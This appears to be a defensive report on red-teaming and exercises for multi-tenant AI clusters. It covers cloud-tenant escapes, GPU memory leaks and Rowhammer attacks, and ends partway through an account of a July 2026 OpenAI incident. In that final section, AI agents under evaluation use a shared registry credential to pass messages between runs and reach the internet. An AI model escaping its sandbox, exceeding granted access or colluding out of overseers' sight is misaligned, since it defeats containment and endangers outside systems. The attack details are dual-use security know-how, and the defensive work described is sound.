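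The gap about other tenants affects players' behavior the most. In the French story, Novatrade can deal with its leak without knowing that the airport exists, but the supplier of a shared cluster can't finish with one customer until it has considered the rest. Suppose the hospitals report that a stranger has read their letters. The fictional service has to ask whether the stranger came through the hospitals' own account, so that the other thirty customers may be safe, or through the node or the control plane, so that it may have to call all of them. It probably has to decide what to say before it knows the answer.

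These omissions are consistent with the organisers' aims. CISA wanted to learn how government and companies would share information, and ANSSI wanted two professions to talk to each other. Half the participants in either exercise would have struggled to follow a scenario that depended on the permissions of a Kubernetes credential. The gaps matter to an operator who runs one of the downloadable scenarios and concludes that the company has rehearsed the loss of its cluster.

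The French material should be fairly easy to adapt. ANSSI's kit is free and in English, and contains the scenario, guiding questions, a player's guide, and a briefing and background file for facilitators. An operator could keep the supplier, both customers and the concealed first phase, and replace the poisoned data with a stolen cluster credential.

### Related exercises without a compromised AI cluster

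Several larger or more recent exercises have included either AI or shared infrastructure, but apparently not both. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports on sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France about crises caused by cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. The sessions identified governance gaps and priorities for new capabilities, which may help a ministry more than a cluster operator.

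On 18 September 2025, ANSSI and several French partners ran a large national exercise for companies and public bodies, described in ANSSI's *REMPAR25* (2025). According to Afnic, which manages the .fr internet domain and took part, the scenario was a breach at a third party that affected widely used software, with simulated media pressure. Organisations that depended on the software would have faced much the same problem as tenants after a registry compromise, since each had to find out whether the harm had reached it through a product it trusted.

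The European Union's Cyber Europe 2026 exercise simulated attacks on transport, including rail networks and ports. It had more than 5,000 participants, according to Pisonero Hernández. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, players also faced ransomware at transport authorities and the exposure of passengers' data. For the first time in the series, they had to follow the procedure for calling in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which provides outside help with incident response. A compromised AI provider whose cluster served customers in several countries would raise similar coordination problems, but transport companies can't rehearse the technical decisions that provider would face. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said it would analyse the findings in after-action reports.

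The closest match to a compromise of shared infrastructure is a general ANSSI exercise kit that does not involve AI. In ANSSI's *Débriefing « Exercice de simulation de gestion de crise cyber »*, a cloud host installs a corrupted update of the software that monitors its hypervisors. The attackers gain remote access to the administrators' network in the host's data centres, spend several months collecting data from virtual machines, and then encrypt those machines for ransom. The players' organisation loses some of its office services.

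This scenario includes a poisoned update, a compromised management layer and harm to innocent customers. With GPU nodes and model weights added, it would cover much of what the AI exercises leave out. But the players act as a customer, who can look for another provider, restore backups and demand answers from the host. An exercise for the operator of a shared AI cluster also needs players who act as the host, with the authority to cut off a node and a list of everyone whose work was running on it.

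## Security research on hosted AI services, 2024

In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published research on three services that run AI models for customers: Hugging Face, one of the most popular places to share models; Replicate, which serves developers; and SAP AI Core, which serves customers of the business software maker SAP. In each case, Wiz's researchers started with an ordinary customer account and gained access well beyond what a customer should have.

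Wiz has a commercial interest in such findings. Hugging Face was already using Wiz's products when Wiz published the first of them, and Hugging Face's post about the research also praises those products. Wiz also chose which results to publish, so three successes don't show how many services would have withstood the same attempts. The faults were almost certainly real, because all three providers repaired them and Replicate published its own explanation.

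### Model files that run code

Developers often save AI models in pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include arbitrary code. Whoever writes the file can therefore run code on the computer that loads it, before anyone sends the model a prompt. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out in *Pickle in the Middle* that the code runs even before the loading software can check what it has received.

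Wiz researchers copied GPT-2, a small public language model, and changed the copy so that loading it ran their code. They uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model and ran it through the Inference API, which lets people try models without installing anything. Wiz reports that the code ran on Hugging Face's machines. One version of the model still answered ordinary questions as usual, so a check of its replies could easily have missed the change.

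Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled those that looked dangerous, but it still let users run them. It had decided against banning the format for the time being because so many people used it. Instead it relies on scanning, warnings, stronger separation of the machines that run models, and a safer format called safetensors. Scanners are still under development, and in October 2025 VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that works with Hugging Face, was adding support for several tools that look for unsafe loading (VirusTotal, 2025).

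A ban on pickle would have closed this route, but it would not have protected Replicate, whose customers upload whole containers, or SAP, whose customers run their own training programs. An operator should probably treat every uploaded model as an untrusted program and focus on limiting what that program can reach. Retraining the models would not have repaired these faults, though Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*, might have led readers to blame the models.

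### From a workload to its node's identity

The uploaded model ran in a container on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. A machine in Amazon's cloud can get information about itself and temporary credentials from a local metadata service, and it needs some of those credentials to work as part of the cluster. By default, containers on the machine can use the service too. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns of the same default on other large clouds, including Microsoft's and Google's.

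With the credentials from the metadata service, the researchers could pose as the node to the control plane. A node has to give each container the passwords and keys that its program needs, so the agent on a node may read the secrets of all workloads assigned to that node, according to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*. If the hospitals' job runs on the same node as the attacker's, those secrets include the key to the hospitals' storage. The control plane checks that the request carries the node's identity, but that identity is the same whether the node's agent or a customer's model sent the request.

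An attacker whose job exposes only one node's secrets can collect secrets from other nodes by submitting more jobs. If the scheduler places each job at random on one of ten nodes, twenty jobs will on average reach 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the nodes.

At Hugging Face, the researchers listed the workloads in the cluster and looked at the secrets attached to their own workload. Wiz says these secrets made lateral movement possible but does not say which systems they gave access to. It also says it used "container escape techniques", although the detailed account describes borrowed credentials rather than control of the node's operating system. An alarm for programs breaking out of containers might therefore not have gone off. The control plane's log is a better place to look for this kind of attack, since sudden requests made with a node's identity for information about workloads across the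 cluster should stand out.

AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking* gives two ways to stop containers from reaching the metadata service. An operator can block access with a network policy, or limit the service's replies to one network hop, so that they reach the node but not the containers on it. The hop limit doesn't work for containers that use the node's own network connection, and AWS recommends forbidding untrusted workloads from using it.

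Some defaults have improved since the research. AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* describes a managed version of Kubernetes that sets the hop limit to one and gives nodes fewer permissions. By default, Kubernetes 1.34 and later versions also stop nodes from reading other nodes' records, though each node still needs the secrets of its own workloads.

Engineers can easily undo the repair by accident. HCLSoftware recommends a limit of two hops when running its software on Amazon's Kubernetes service, to stop errors in a storage component. An engineer who follows this advice may again let every container on the node obtain the node's credentials. A red team should therefore repeat the test after configuration changes, even if the system passed the year before.

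Unit 42 found a similar combination at Google in 2026. A flaw in the upload software for Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, let an outsider replace a customer's model with one that ran code when the service loaded it. The code could then obtain the serving program's identity, which in Unit 42's test environment could read models from other deployments. Google finished fixing the flaw in April 2026.

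### Overwriting other customers' images

Hugging Face also hosts customers' applications in a service called Spaces. The customer supplies instructions for building a container image, and Hugging Face builds and runs the image. Wiz's researchers found that the running application was well isolated, but that the build process, which also executes the customer's instructions, was connected to an internal registry that stored other customers' images. A red team that tested only the running application would have missed this connection.

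The build could download any image in that registry and upload a replacement. In its database of cloud threats, Wiz attributes this to a misconfigured scope, meaning the registry gave the build rights to far more than its own customer's images.

An attacker with read access to such a registry can copy the images, including any private code in them and any passwords left there by mistake. The operator can't get the copies back, but it can revoke the attacker's access and replace the passwords.

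Write access is worse than read access, because an altered image runs with another customer's credentials, and revoking the access doesn't remove the attacker's code. The operator has to find every altered image, every machine that downloaded one and every credential those machines held.

Few programs need to both download and upload images. A node has to download images, and a build has to upload its own image without access to anyone else's. To prevent this kind of attack, Wiz recommends limiting access to registries and requiring authentication even on internal ones. Authentication alone would give little protection if all builds used the same password. The operator can detect an overwritten image by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each image after the build and checking it before the image starts. The fingerprint has to be stored where the customer's build can't change it.

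### The shared network at Replicate

At Replicate, several controls worked. The researchers' container had no special rights over its node and no credentials for the control plane. But Kubernetes runs related containers in groups called pods, and the containers in a pod share a network. Replicate had put each customer's model in a pod with a trusted program, "director", which sent the model its instructions and communicated with Replicate's internal systems.

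Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers could read director's unencrypted traffic and found that it had an open connection to a central queue of customers' requests. They had no password for the queue, but they could insert their own instructions into the connection. This let them intercept a request and its result, and they showed that they could change the result before it went back. An attacker could have read or altered prompts and replies across the platform, and might have queried customers' private models.

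In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (2024), Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain that the attack needed both privileged network access for the model's container and unencrypted traffic from director. Replicate knew it had to encrypt this traffic but thought its network isolation gave it more time, because it had missed that the two containers shared a network. A tabletop exercise that winter would probably not have revealed the mistake.

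Replicate first planned to encrypt the traffic. Wiz advised removing the containers' privileged network access if possible, and Replicate did so within a day, on 2 February 2024. It finished encrypting all internal traffic from the models' pods on 20 February.

Many customers still shared one queue after both repairs. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two Wiz researchers, later described reaching the queue again through a flaw in GPU software, this time with a password they found on the node.

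Detection would have been difficult because someone who only listens to traffic may leave no trace. Changes to a request are easier to find if the operator keeps a separate record of what each customer submitted and where the result should go.

### The trusted internal network at SAP

Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the researchers started as an SAP customer with basic permissions. They didn't need a flaw to run code, because SAP AI Core runs customers' training programs by design. SAP had blocked the most dangerous container settings and put a filter between each workload and the internal network, but it had not blocked a setting that let a customer's program run as the same user as the filter. The filter's rules exempted that user, so the researchers' traffic passed freely.

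Several services behind the filter were open to anyone who could connect. These included file stores containing customers' code and training data, and a logging service that exposed the keys to its own storage. The worst fault was in a deployment service that accepted instructions without authentication. The researchers used it to become administrators of the whole cluster and to obtain credentials for downloading from and uploading to SAP's internal registry.

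With administrator access, they could read the keys that customers had stored with SAP for other services, such as Amazon accounts. This put systems that SAP didn't run at risk too. A customer whose key leaked would have had to replace it, even if the intruder never touched its models at SAP.

Wiz argues that if the internal services had required authentication, this would have been a minor incident instead of a complete takeover. That seems right for the deployment service, since the filter's failure alone did not give anyone control of the cluster. Onapsis, another security vendor, also criticises the internal applications in *Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services* and concludes that companies should monitor such services continuously. Anyone monitoring them should fairly easily notice a customer's training job that starts contacting dozens of internal machines.

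| Service | Starting access | Boundary that failed | Possible reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Inference API | Ordinary account, uploaded model | Between a workload and its node's identity | Secrets of workloads on the node, and whatever those secrets open | Hugging Face reports the issues resolved; Wiz recommends blocking access to the node's credentials |
| Hugging Face, Spaces | Ordinary account, build recipe | Between one customer's build and other customers' images | Every image in the registry, and the applications that run them | Hugging Face reports the issues resolved; Wiz recommends authentication and narrower access |
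| Replicate | Uploaded model container | Between the model and the trusted program beside it | Customers' prompts and results, perhaps their private models | Removal of privileged network access, then encryption |
| SAP AI Core | Customer account with basic permissions | The network filter, then unprotected internal services | The cluster, the registries and customers' accounts elsewhere | SAP fixed all reported flaws and replaced exposed secrets |

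Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak concluded from the research that containers are not a strong enough barrier between tenants, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion in its tests of GPU clouds, but the cases in the table only weakly support it.

A separate virtual machine for each tenant would have limited what the node's identity could expose at Hugging Face, because the node would have held only one tenant's secrets. It would not have narrowed the build's rights in the registry or put passwords on SAP's internal services. At Replicate, director would probably have been inside the same virtual machine as the model. An operator who only bought stronger isolation for its nodes would leave most of these faults in place.

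### Customers' data, disclosure and detection

Wiz's researchers took some care with other people's data. At Replicate, they planned to prove access by altering a request from their own second account. At SAP, they looked up the secrets stored in their own account, which was enough to show that an administrator could read such secrets in plain text. At Hugging Face, they uploaded the altered model privately so that no other user could load it by mistake. Wiz says it could have overwritten images in the registry, but does not say that it overwrote any.

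Using a second account or a test tenant doesn't remove all the risk to other customers. The researchers had to find their own item in a live queue, take it out and put it back, and a mistake could have affected another customer's request. At SAP, they listed files in folders labelled with customer numbers. File names can be confidential too, especially if they describe a patient or an unannounced product.

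Wiz's accounts of how much customer data its researchers accessed are also hard to reconcile. Its posts on Replicate and SAP say that "no customer data was compromised". But Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, told TechTarget, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2024) likewise claim access to customers' private models and prompts in *Isolation or Hallucination*, the summary of their conference talk. Perhaps "accessed" means that the researchers had permission to open the files, and "compromised" means that nobody misused them. Customers can't tell from these words whether anyone opened their files. A red team's report should state separately what the team could have read, what it listed and what it opened.

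Disclosure mostly went well. Wiz reported the flaws privately and gave the providers time to fix them before publishing. TechTarget reports that Ben-Sasson praised all three providers for their cooperation. SAP took the longest. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix with two new flaws. Kovacs, in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*, counts five flaws, all of which SAP had patched by 15 May, 111 days after the first report. SAP might have considered the matter closed in February if nobody had tried to bypass the first fix.

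These dates measure how quickly a provider acts on a detailed report from a friendly expert, not how quickly its staff would notice an intruder, work out what the intruder had reached and decide which customers to warn. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone at the three companies noticed its researchers before they reported themselves. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw at Replicate, but they don't say which logs they had, and an eavesdropper might not have appeared in them.

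TechTarget also mentions that Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces in June 2024 and reset keys and tokens. The company could therefore detect some intruders that summer, but this does not show whether it would have caught Wiz's researchers or how it would cope with a larger attack, which it faced in July 2026.

### Objectives for a red team

Each boundary that failed can become an objective with a clear result. For the fictional service that hosts the hospitals' model, they could be:

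- **Node identity.** From an ordinary job, obtain the node's credentials and use them to read a marked secret that belongs to the test tenant. The operator should place both jobs on the same node, or the team may fail only because the secret was elsewhere.
- **Registry.** From a customer's build, replace the test tenant's image with a harmless marked copy and see whether the test tenant's application runs it. The team should report separately whether it could download the original.
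- **Shared network.** From inside a model's container, read or alter a marked request from the test tenant. It is safer to try this first on a copy of the queue.
- **Network filter.** From a restricted training job, connect to a dummy internal server that no customer should be able to reach.
- **Internal services.** From a position inside the network that the operator provides, change the test tenant's workload without presenting a credential.

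The team should attempt the last objective even if the network filter holds. At SAP, a working filter would have kept the researchers out but left the services behind it unprotected against the next person who found a way in. For every objective, the team should also record when it made each attempt and when the operator's staff first noticed it, information that is missing from Wiz's research.

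## GPU node compromise

In their 2024 research on hosted AI services, Wiz's researchers reached other customers mainly through credentials, registries and internal services. Researchers have also demonstrated three ways to attack the GPU node itself: escaping from a container through a flaw in the GPU software, reading data that another tenant's program left in GPU memory, and flipping bits in that memory. An operator can test for container escapes on real machines, but it should test for leftover data only on a node without customers. It should cover bit flips only in discussion, because causing them crashes GPUs and can corrupt data without anyone noticing.

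### Container escape through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A container can't use a GPU until something on the host connects it to the GPU and its driver. On NVIDIA machines, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually does this. When a container starts, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks to set up the connection. Only the host can change what a container has access to, so the hooks run with the host's privileges. A mistake in a hook is therefore much more dangerous than a mistake in a customer's own program.

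Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a mistake, a publicly known flaw listed as CVE-2025-23266. One of the hooks accepted settings from the container image. Customers supply the images, so a malicious customer could make a privileged program on the host run their own code and gain full control of the node. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

The toolkit had had serious flaws before. In 2024 Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, another container escape that gave an attacker full control of the host. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 11 February reported CVE-2025-23359, which affected the toolkit in its default configuration and let an attacker change something after a program had checked it but before the program used it. Operators should plan for more flaws like these, since the toolkit had three in about a year.

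Wiz estimated that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments. The estimate probably comes from the environments Wiz scans for its customers, who aren't a random sample of cloud users. It is also a poor measure of how many tenants were in danger, because a company that runs only its own images on its own nodes may have the vulnerable version but no hostile tenants sharing them.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Many clusters get the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs GPU software on the nodes of a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz lists Operator version 25.3.1 as affected, but a table of NVIDIA fixes from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, lists it as the repaired version. Engineers can avoid relying on either source by checking which toolkit version each node runs. Commercial scanners automate this check. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8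 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, for example, flags any older version. Administrators who couldn't upgrade at once could switch off the faulty hook.

Wiz recommends first patching the nodes that run container images from public or untrusted sources. For the fictional service, that means every node that accepts customers' images. Wiz points out that internet exposure, which security teams often use to decide what to patch first, is irrelevant here because the attack arrives inside a container image.

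A scanner shows that a node is vulnerable, but staff have to monitor the host to detect an attack. The attacker's code runs outside the container while the container is still starting, so a monitor inside the container would probably miss it. A monitor on the host might detect the toolkit starting a program or writing a file that it normally never touches. The operator can also keep the images customers submit, so investigators can search them when the next flaw becomes public.

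A red team can test this live on a spare node that holds only test tenants. It can try to exploit known flaws with a harmless program that leaves a marker on the host. If the node is up to date, the attempts should fail. That would confirm that the patches work, but the operator would learn little about flaws discovered later.

The exercise is more useful if it assumes that an undiscovered flaw already exists. The operator gives the team full control of the test node, and the team finds out whether it can read the test tenants' markers, what the node's credentials give access to, and how long staff take to notice. The findings remain relevant after NVIDIA's next update. If each tenant has its own virtual machine, the team should start with control of one and try to escape it.

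### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU divides its work among compute units, each with a small, fast local memory that programs use as scratch space. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reported that some GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so a program could read what the previous one had left there, even if the two belonged to different users or ran in different containers.

Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits tested GPUs by having one program fill the local memory with a known value and another program look for it. They then built a demonstration on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. One user ran a language model with seven billion parameters in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, while another user on the same machine read data the model left in the GPU's local memory.

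Each time the listener ran a program on the GPU, it could collect about 5.5 MB, the card's entire local memory (84 compute units with 64 KB each). Over one query to the model, the leak added up to about 181 MB, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

The attack required a copy of the weights of the model's last layer, because the listener stole the data going into that layer and repeated the final calculation. The listener could get the weights because the model was public. The hospitals' fine-tuned model isn't public, but that may not help much, because some common fine-tuning methods leave the last layer exactly as it was in the public base model.

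LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said that their devices were not affected, and Sorensen and Khlaaf found no leak on two Intel GPUs. The two researchers suggest that NVIDIA may have known about this kind of problem from earlier research that found similar leaks on its GPUs. Most large AI clusters use NVIDIA GPUs, so LeftoverLocals itself probably never threatened them. It is still a good reason to test whatever GPUs a cluster has, since four other manufacturers missed it.

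By 1 February 2024, Imagination had released a fix and Qualcomm had patched some devices. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked data when the researchers retested it in January. AMD confirmed that its devices remained vulnerable and was still investigating what to do. Operators with AMD nodes should check AMD's current advice for their exact model.

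Developers can also protect themselves by making every GPU program clear its local memory before it ends. This is difficult in practice, since the code that uses local memory is often deep inside libraries, and the compiler may remove the clearing step because nothing later in the program depends on it. It is simpler for an operator to give each tenant a whole GPU and clear all its memory before the next tenant gets it.

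Staff have almost no chance of noticing the theft, because the GPU doesn't log attempts to read leftover memory. The best evidence is probably the scheduler's records, which show which tenants used the same GPU as a suspect account, and when. The operator can use these records to identify tenants who might have lost data, but not to confirm which of them did. If the operator deletes the records after a month, it may not be able to identify those tenants.

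The marker check makes a good live test as long as no customers are on the node. On a GPU in normal use, the red team's program could pick up real customers' data, which would be the kind of breach the test is meant to detect. Two test tenants should instead take turns on an emptied node with the same GPU model, driver and settings as the rest of the cluster. The operator should repeat the test after driver updates.

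The response is easy to simulate. The facilitator gives staff an invented fragment of a discharge letter and the name of the account that supposedly stole it, then tests whether they can list every tenant that shared a GPU with that account in the past three months.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in closely packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row thousands of times in quick succession, which can make charge leak in neighbouring rows and flip bits between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't need permission to access the data that changes. Researchers have attacked ordinary computer memory this way for more than a decade.

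*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate GPU with its own memory. The target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that some clouds also rent out. GPU memory is divided into many banks. Attacking four of them caused eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank.

One flip can ruin a model if it hits the right place, so eight can matter even in a memory of some 400 billion bits. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign, a five-bit exponent and a fraction. The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

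The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models. A flip in that position cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and none of the others kept more than 0.12%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about 30 minutes, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy 99% of a model's accuracy.

The damage depended heavily on which bit flipped. Two of the four flips the researchers tried landed in the fraction and had almost no effect. None of the eight flips could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. The attack also required the attacker and victim to take turns on the same GPU, with error correction switched off.

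The damage from GPUHammer would be fairly easy to notice and repair. A model that gets almost everything wrong fails any routine check, and reloading the weights from storage restores it, because the bit flips affect only the copy in GPU memory. The demonstrated attack could sabotage another tenant's model but not steal it.

In April 2026 researchers published three bit-flip attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, that can give an attacker control of the host. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. With altered tables, an ordinary program can read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers copied secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model.

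An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can then try to reach the host's memory. The IOMMU, a hardware component, limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), one route to the host required the IOMMU to be off, the default in the machine's basic settings. Another route, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU on, because it corrupted data that the GPU is allowed to write and NVIDIA's driver on the host trusts.

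These attacks also weaken the case for relying solely on a separate GPU for each tenant. An attacker with its own GPU can't damage a neighbour's data on that GPU, but it can still try to take over the host. On a node with eight GPUs and eight tenants, this puts the other seven tenants at risk.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature partitions a GPU so that each tenant has separate memory channels and two tenants' data never share a bank. Lin and colleagues point out in the GPUHammer paper that this prevents their attack on a neighbour's model. But MIG is mainly available on server GPUs that use HBM, a different type of memory on which nobody has yet publicly demonstrated the attack. GPUs known to be vulnerable are therefore less likely to support MIG. The researchers also left open whether other Rowhammer attacks would work on a partitioned GPU.

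### What error correction stops

In 2025 NVIDIA advised GPU owners to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from their experiments in *GPUThor* that the A6000 uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The effect of an attack depends on how many bits flip in the same 16-byte block.

| Flipped bits in a block | What ECC does | Consequence | What staff can see |
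|---|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit | None | The count of corrected errors goes up |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it | The GPU stops and needs a reset | An error in the log, a reset, and a retired row of memory |
| Three | May mistake the error for a single flip and "correct" the wrong bit | The program carries on with wrong data | Possibly one more corrected error |

ECC stopped the attacks that preceded GPUThor because they caused too few bit flips for two to land in the same block. But in the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

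With ECC off, GPUThor caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the four workstation cards tested, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. The researchers tested only the A6000 with ECC on. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch ECC on, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is wrong to say that the attack worked with ECC on all four. The provider's other customers can't use the recommended defence either.

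An attacker can use these errors to keep a node out of service. The A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour of attack, and Lin and colleagues cite a typical recovery time of 0.3 hours for a cloud node. At those rates, the node would be down for 0.3 of every 1.3 hours, or about 23% of the time. Each error also ends every other job on that GPU, though server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine such an error to the program that caused it.

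The researchers also gained control of the host with ECC on. The silent error was enough even with the IOMMU on. They could also use the detected errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each one, but only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

ECC and the IOMMU therefore protect the host much better together than separately. With both on, only the silent error led to control of the host, and the researchers found one such error in four banks. That is a small sample from a single card. With ECC off, the A5000 produced more than three times as many flips per gigabyte as that card, but the researchers could not test it with ECC on.

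OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, forwarded NVIDIA's updated advice to the organisations that provide its machines. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, reviewing how tenants share GPUs, and monitoring memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. OSG also checked its past inventory and found two GPU models with GDDR6 memory, although NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that either is vulnerable.

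An inventory like this is the best place to start, because vulnerability depends heavily on the type of memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, but the attacks failed on the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7. GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM cards tested. On current evidence, a large training cluster with HBM is therefore at much lower risk than a cheap inference service that runs on workstation cards.

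These failed attempts don't prove that HBM is safe. In 2025, an attack on the A6000 produced eight bit flips across four banks. A year later, a better attack on the same model produced more than 14,000 per bank.

A sudden rise in corrected errors or retired rows could reveal an attack. But the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent error doesn't cause the GPU to retire a row.

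Staff may also mistake the attack for a hardware fault. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, an NVIDIA GPU reports that it qualifies for replacement under warranty. The researchers' A6000 reached that threshold within 18 hours. A hardware technician could reasonably return the card and move the attacker's job to a new one, where the attack would start again.

The best exercise is a discussion, perhaps with simulated alerts, because a live attack could crash other customers' jobs, use up the GPU's spare memory and leave undetected errors. The operator can instead feed invented error counts into a copy of its monitoring system and see whether the hardware team contacts the security team. One failing GPU means little, but if two fail while running the same customer's job, someone should investigate that customer.

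### Are attacks this rare worth an exercise?

An operator with a small security budget might object that these attacks are rare, and some evidence supports this. When CISA assessed CVE-2025-23266 on 18 July 2025, it recorded no exploitation, though it rated the potential technical impact as "total", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The Rowhammer results come from laboratories, and Google paid the GPUBreach team a reward of only $600. France's ANSSI considers stolen accounts and ordinary software flaws more credible threats to AI systems than exotic attacks.

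CISA made its assessment one day after Wiz published the details, so it doesn't cover what happened later. Attackers could also have used LeftoverLocals without leaving a trace. But an operator can't justify spending money to defend against an attack just because it would be invisible, since that argument would apply to any imaginable threat.

The objection is convincing against a live Rowhammer test. A red team with three weeks should spend them on credentials, registries and network boundaries, where Wiz's researchers succeeded three times. The objection is much weaker against testing for container escapes, because the toolkit flaw was an ordinary software mistake that a customer could have exploited just by submitting an image.

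The objection is also weak against a tabletop, which tests how the operator patches its nodes, replaces a suspect one and informs its tenants, rather than the attack itself. The operator will need to do these things after many kinds of failure. A separate tabletop about bit flips wouldn't be worth the months of planning that CISA allows for, but adding half an hour on a compromised GPU node to one that is already planned takes very little extra work.

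Patching is a good subject for an exercise because the scenario can follow a real timeline. Wiz reported CVE-2025-23266 to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published a working exploit two days later.

Suppose the fictional service has 60 GPU nodes. It empties each node before updating it and can spare five at a time. Each group of five takes five hours, which includes waiting for jobs to reach a stopping point, updating the nodes and checking them. The twelve groups take 60 hours, so the last nodes are still vulnerable 12 hours after the example becomes public.

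The service could interrupt customers' jobs, switch off the faulty hook and risk breaking some jobs, or stop accepting new images for a day. The tabletop players have to say who makes that decision at 11 p.m. on a Wednesday. The next such date may be 15 November 2026, when the GPUThor researchers plan to release their code, according to The Next Web. There is no patch to install this time, so an operator with GDDR6 cards has to decide before then whether untrusted tenants can keep using them.

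Besides moving the jobs, staff replacing a node have to decide when to wipe it. Wiping it immediately may destroy evidence of what the attacker did, but the attacker may still be there while the node keeps running. Staff also have to identify and revoke the credentials the node held. The facilitator can ask whether the service has a spare node with the right GPUs, or whether the hospitals' model would be offline until one arrives.

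Notifying tenants is the hardest part, because the evidence will usually be incomplete. After a container escape, the service's operators know that the attacker could have read everything on the node, but after a leak from GPU memory, they may know only that the hospitals' job ran on the same GPU as the attacker's for six hours. The players should draft the message to the hospitals from that evidence, and the legal team should say whether it is enough to require notice.

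## The package registry compromise at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI misused a shared package registry to reach outside systems, including Hugging Face's. One OpenAI team had noticed odd behaviour in late May, and on-call staff had looked into an alert on 27 June. Responders rebuilt the registry on 6 July, but the agents had internet access again by 8 July. The incident is useful for exercises because staff could have shortened it by making different decisions with information the company already had.

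Most of the public evidence about those decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike checked the report's key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour, so the account of how staff responded is largely OpenAI's own.

### A shared credential and a way out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each run had its own container, but all the runs shared the same research environment.

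Many containers had no direct internet access but still needed software packages. OpenAI therefore hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package registry made by JFrog, which fetched packages from public sources and passed them to the containers. This kept containers from connecting directly to public registries and made downloads more reliable, but the design had two weaknesses.

The first was that many workloads used the same registry credential. Agents in separate runs used it to exchange messages by leaving files in the registry, without exploiting any flaw. A shared credential also makes an intruder harder to trace, because the registry's log shows the same identity for every run. Staff can't revoke the credential for one run without cutting off the rest. The usual fix is to give each run its own short-lived credential that allows only downloads.

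The second weakness was that the registry had internet access that the containers lacked, so anyone who could make the registry send requests could reach the internet through it. An operator can detect this misuse by comparing the registry's outgoing connections with the short list of package sources it needs. On 8 July, the first outside address the agents reached was a public bug-tracking page, which a package registry has no reason to visit.

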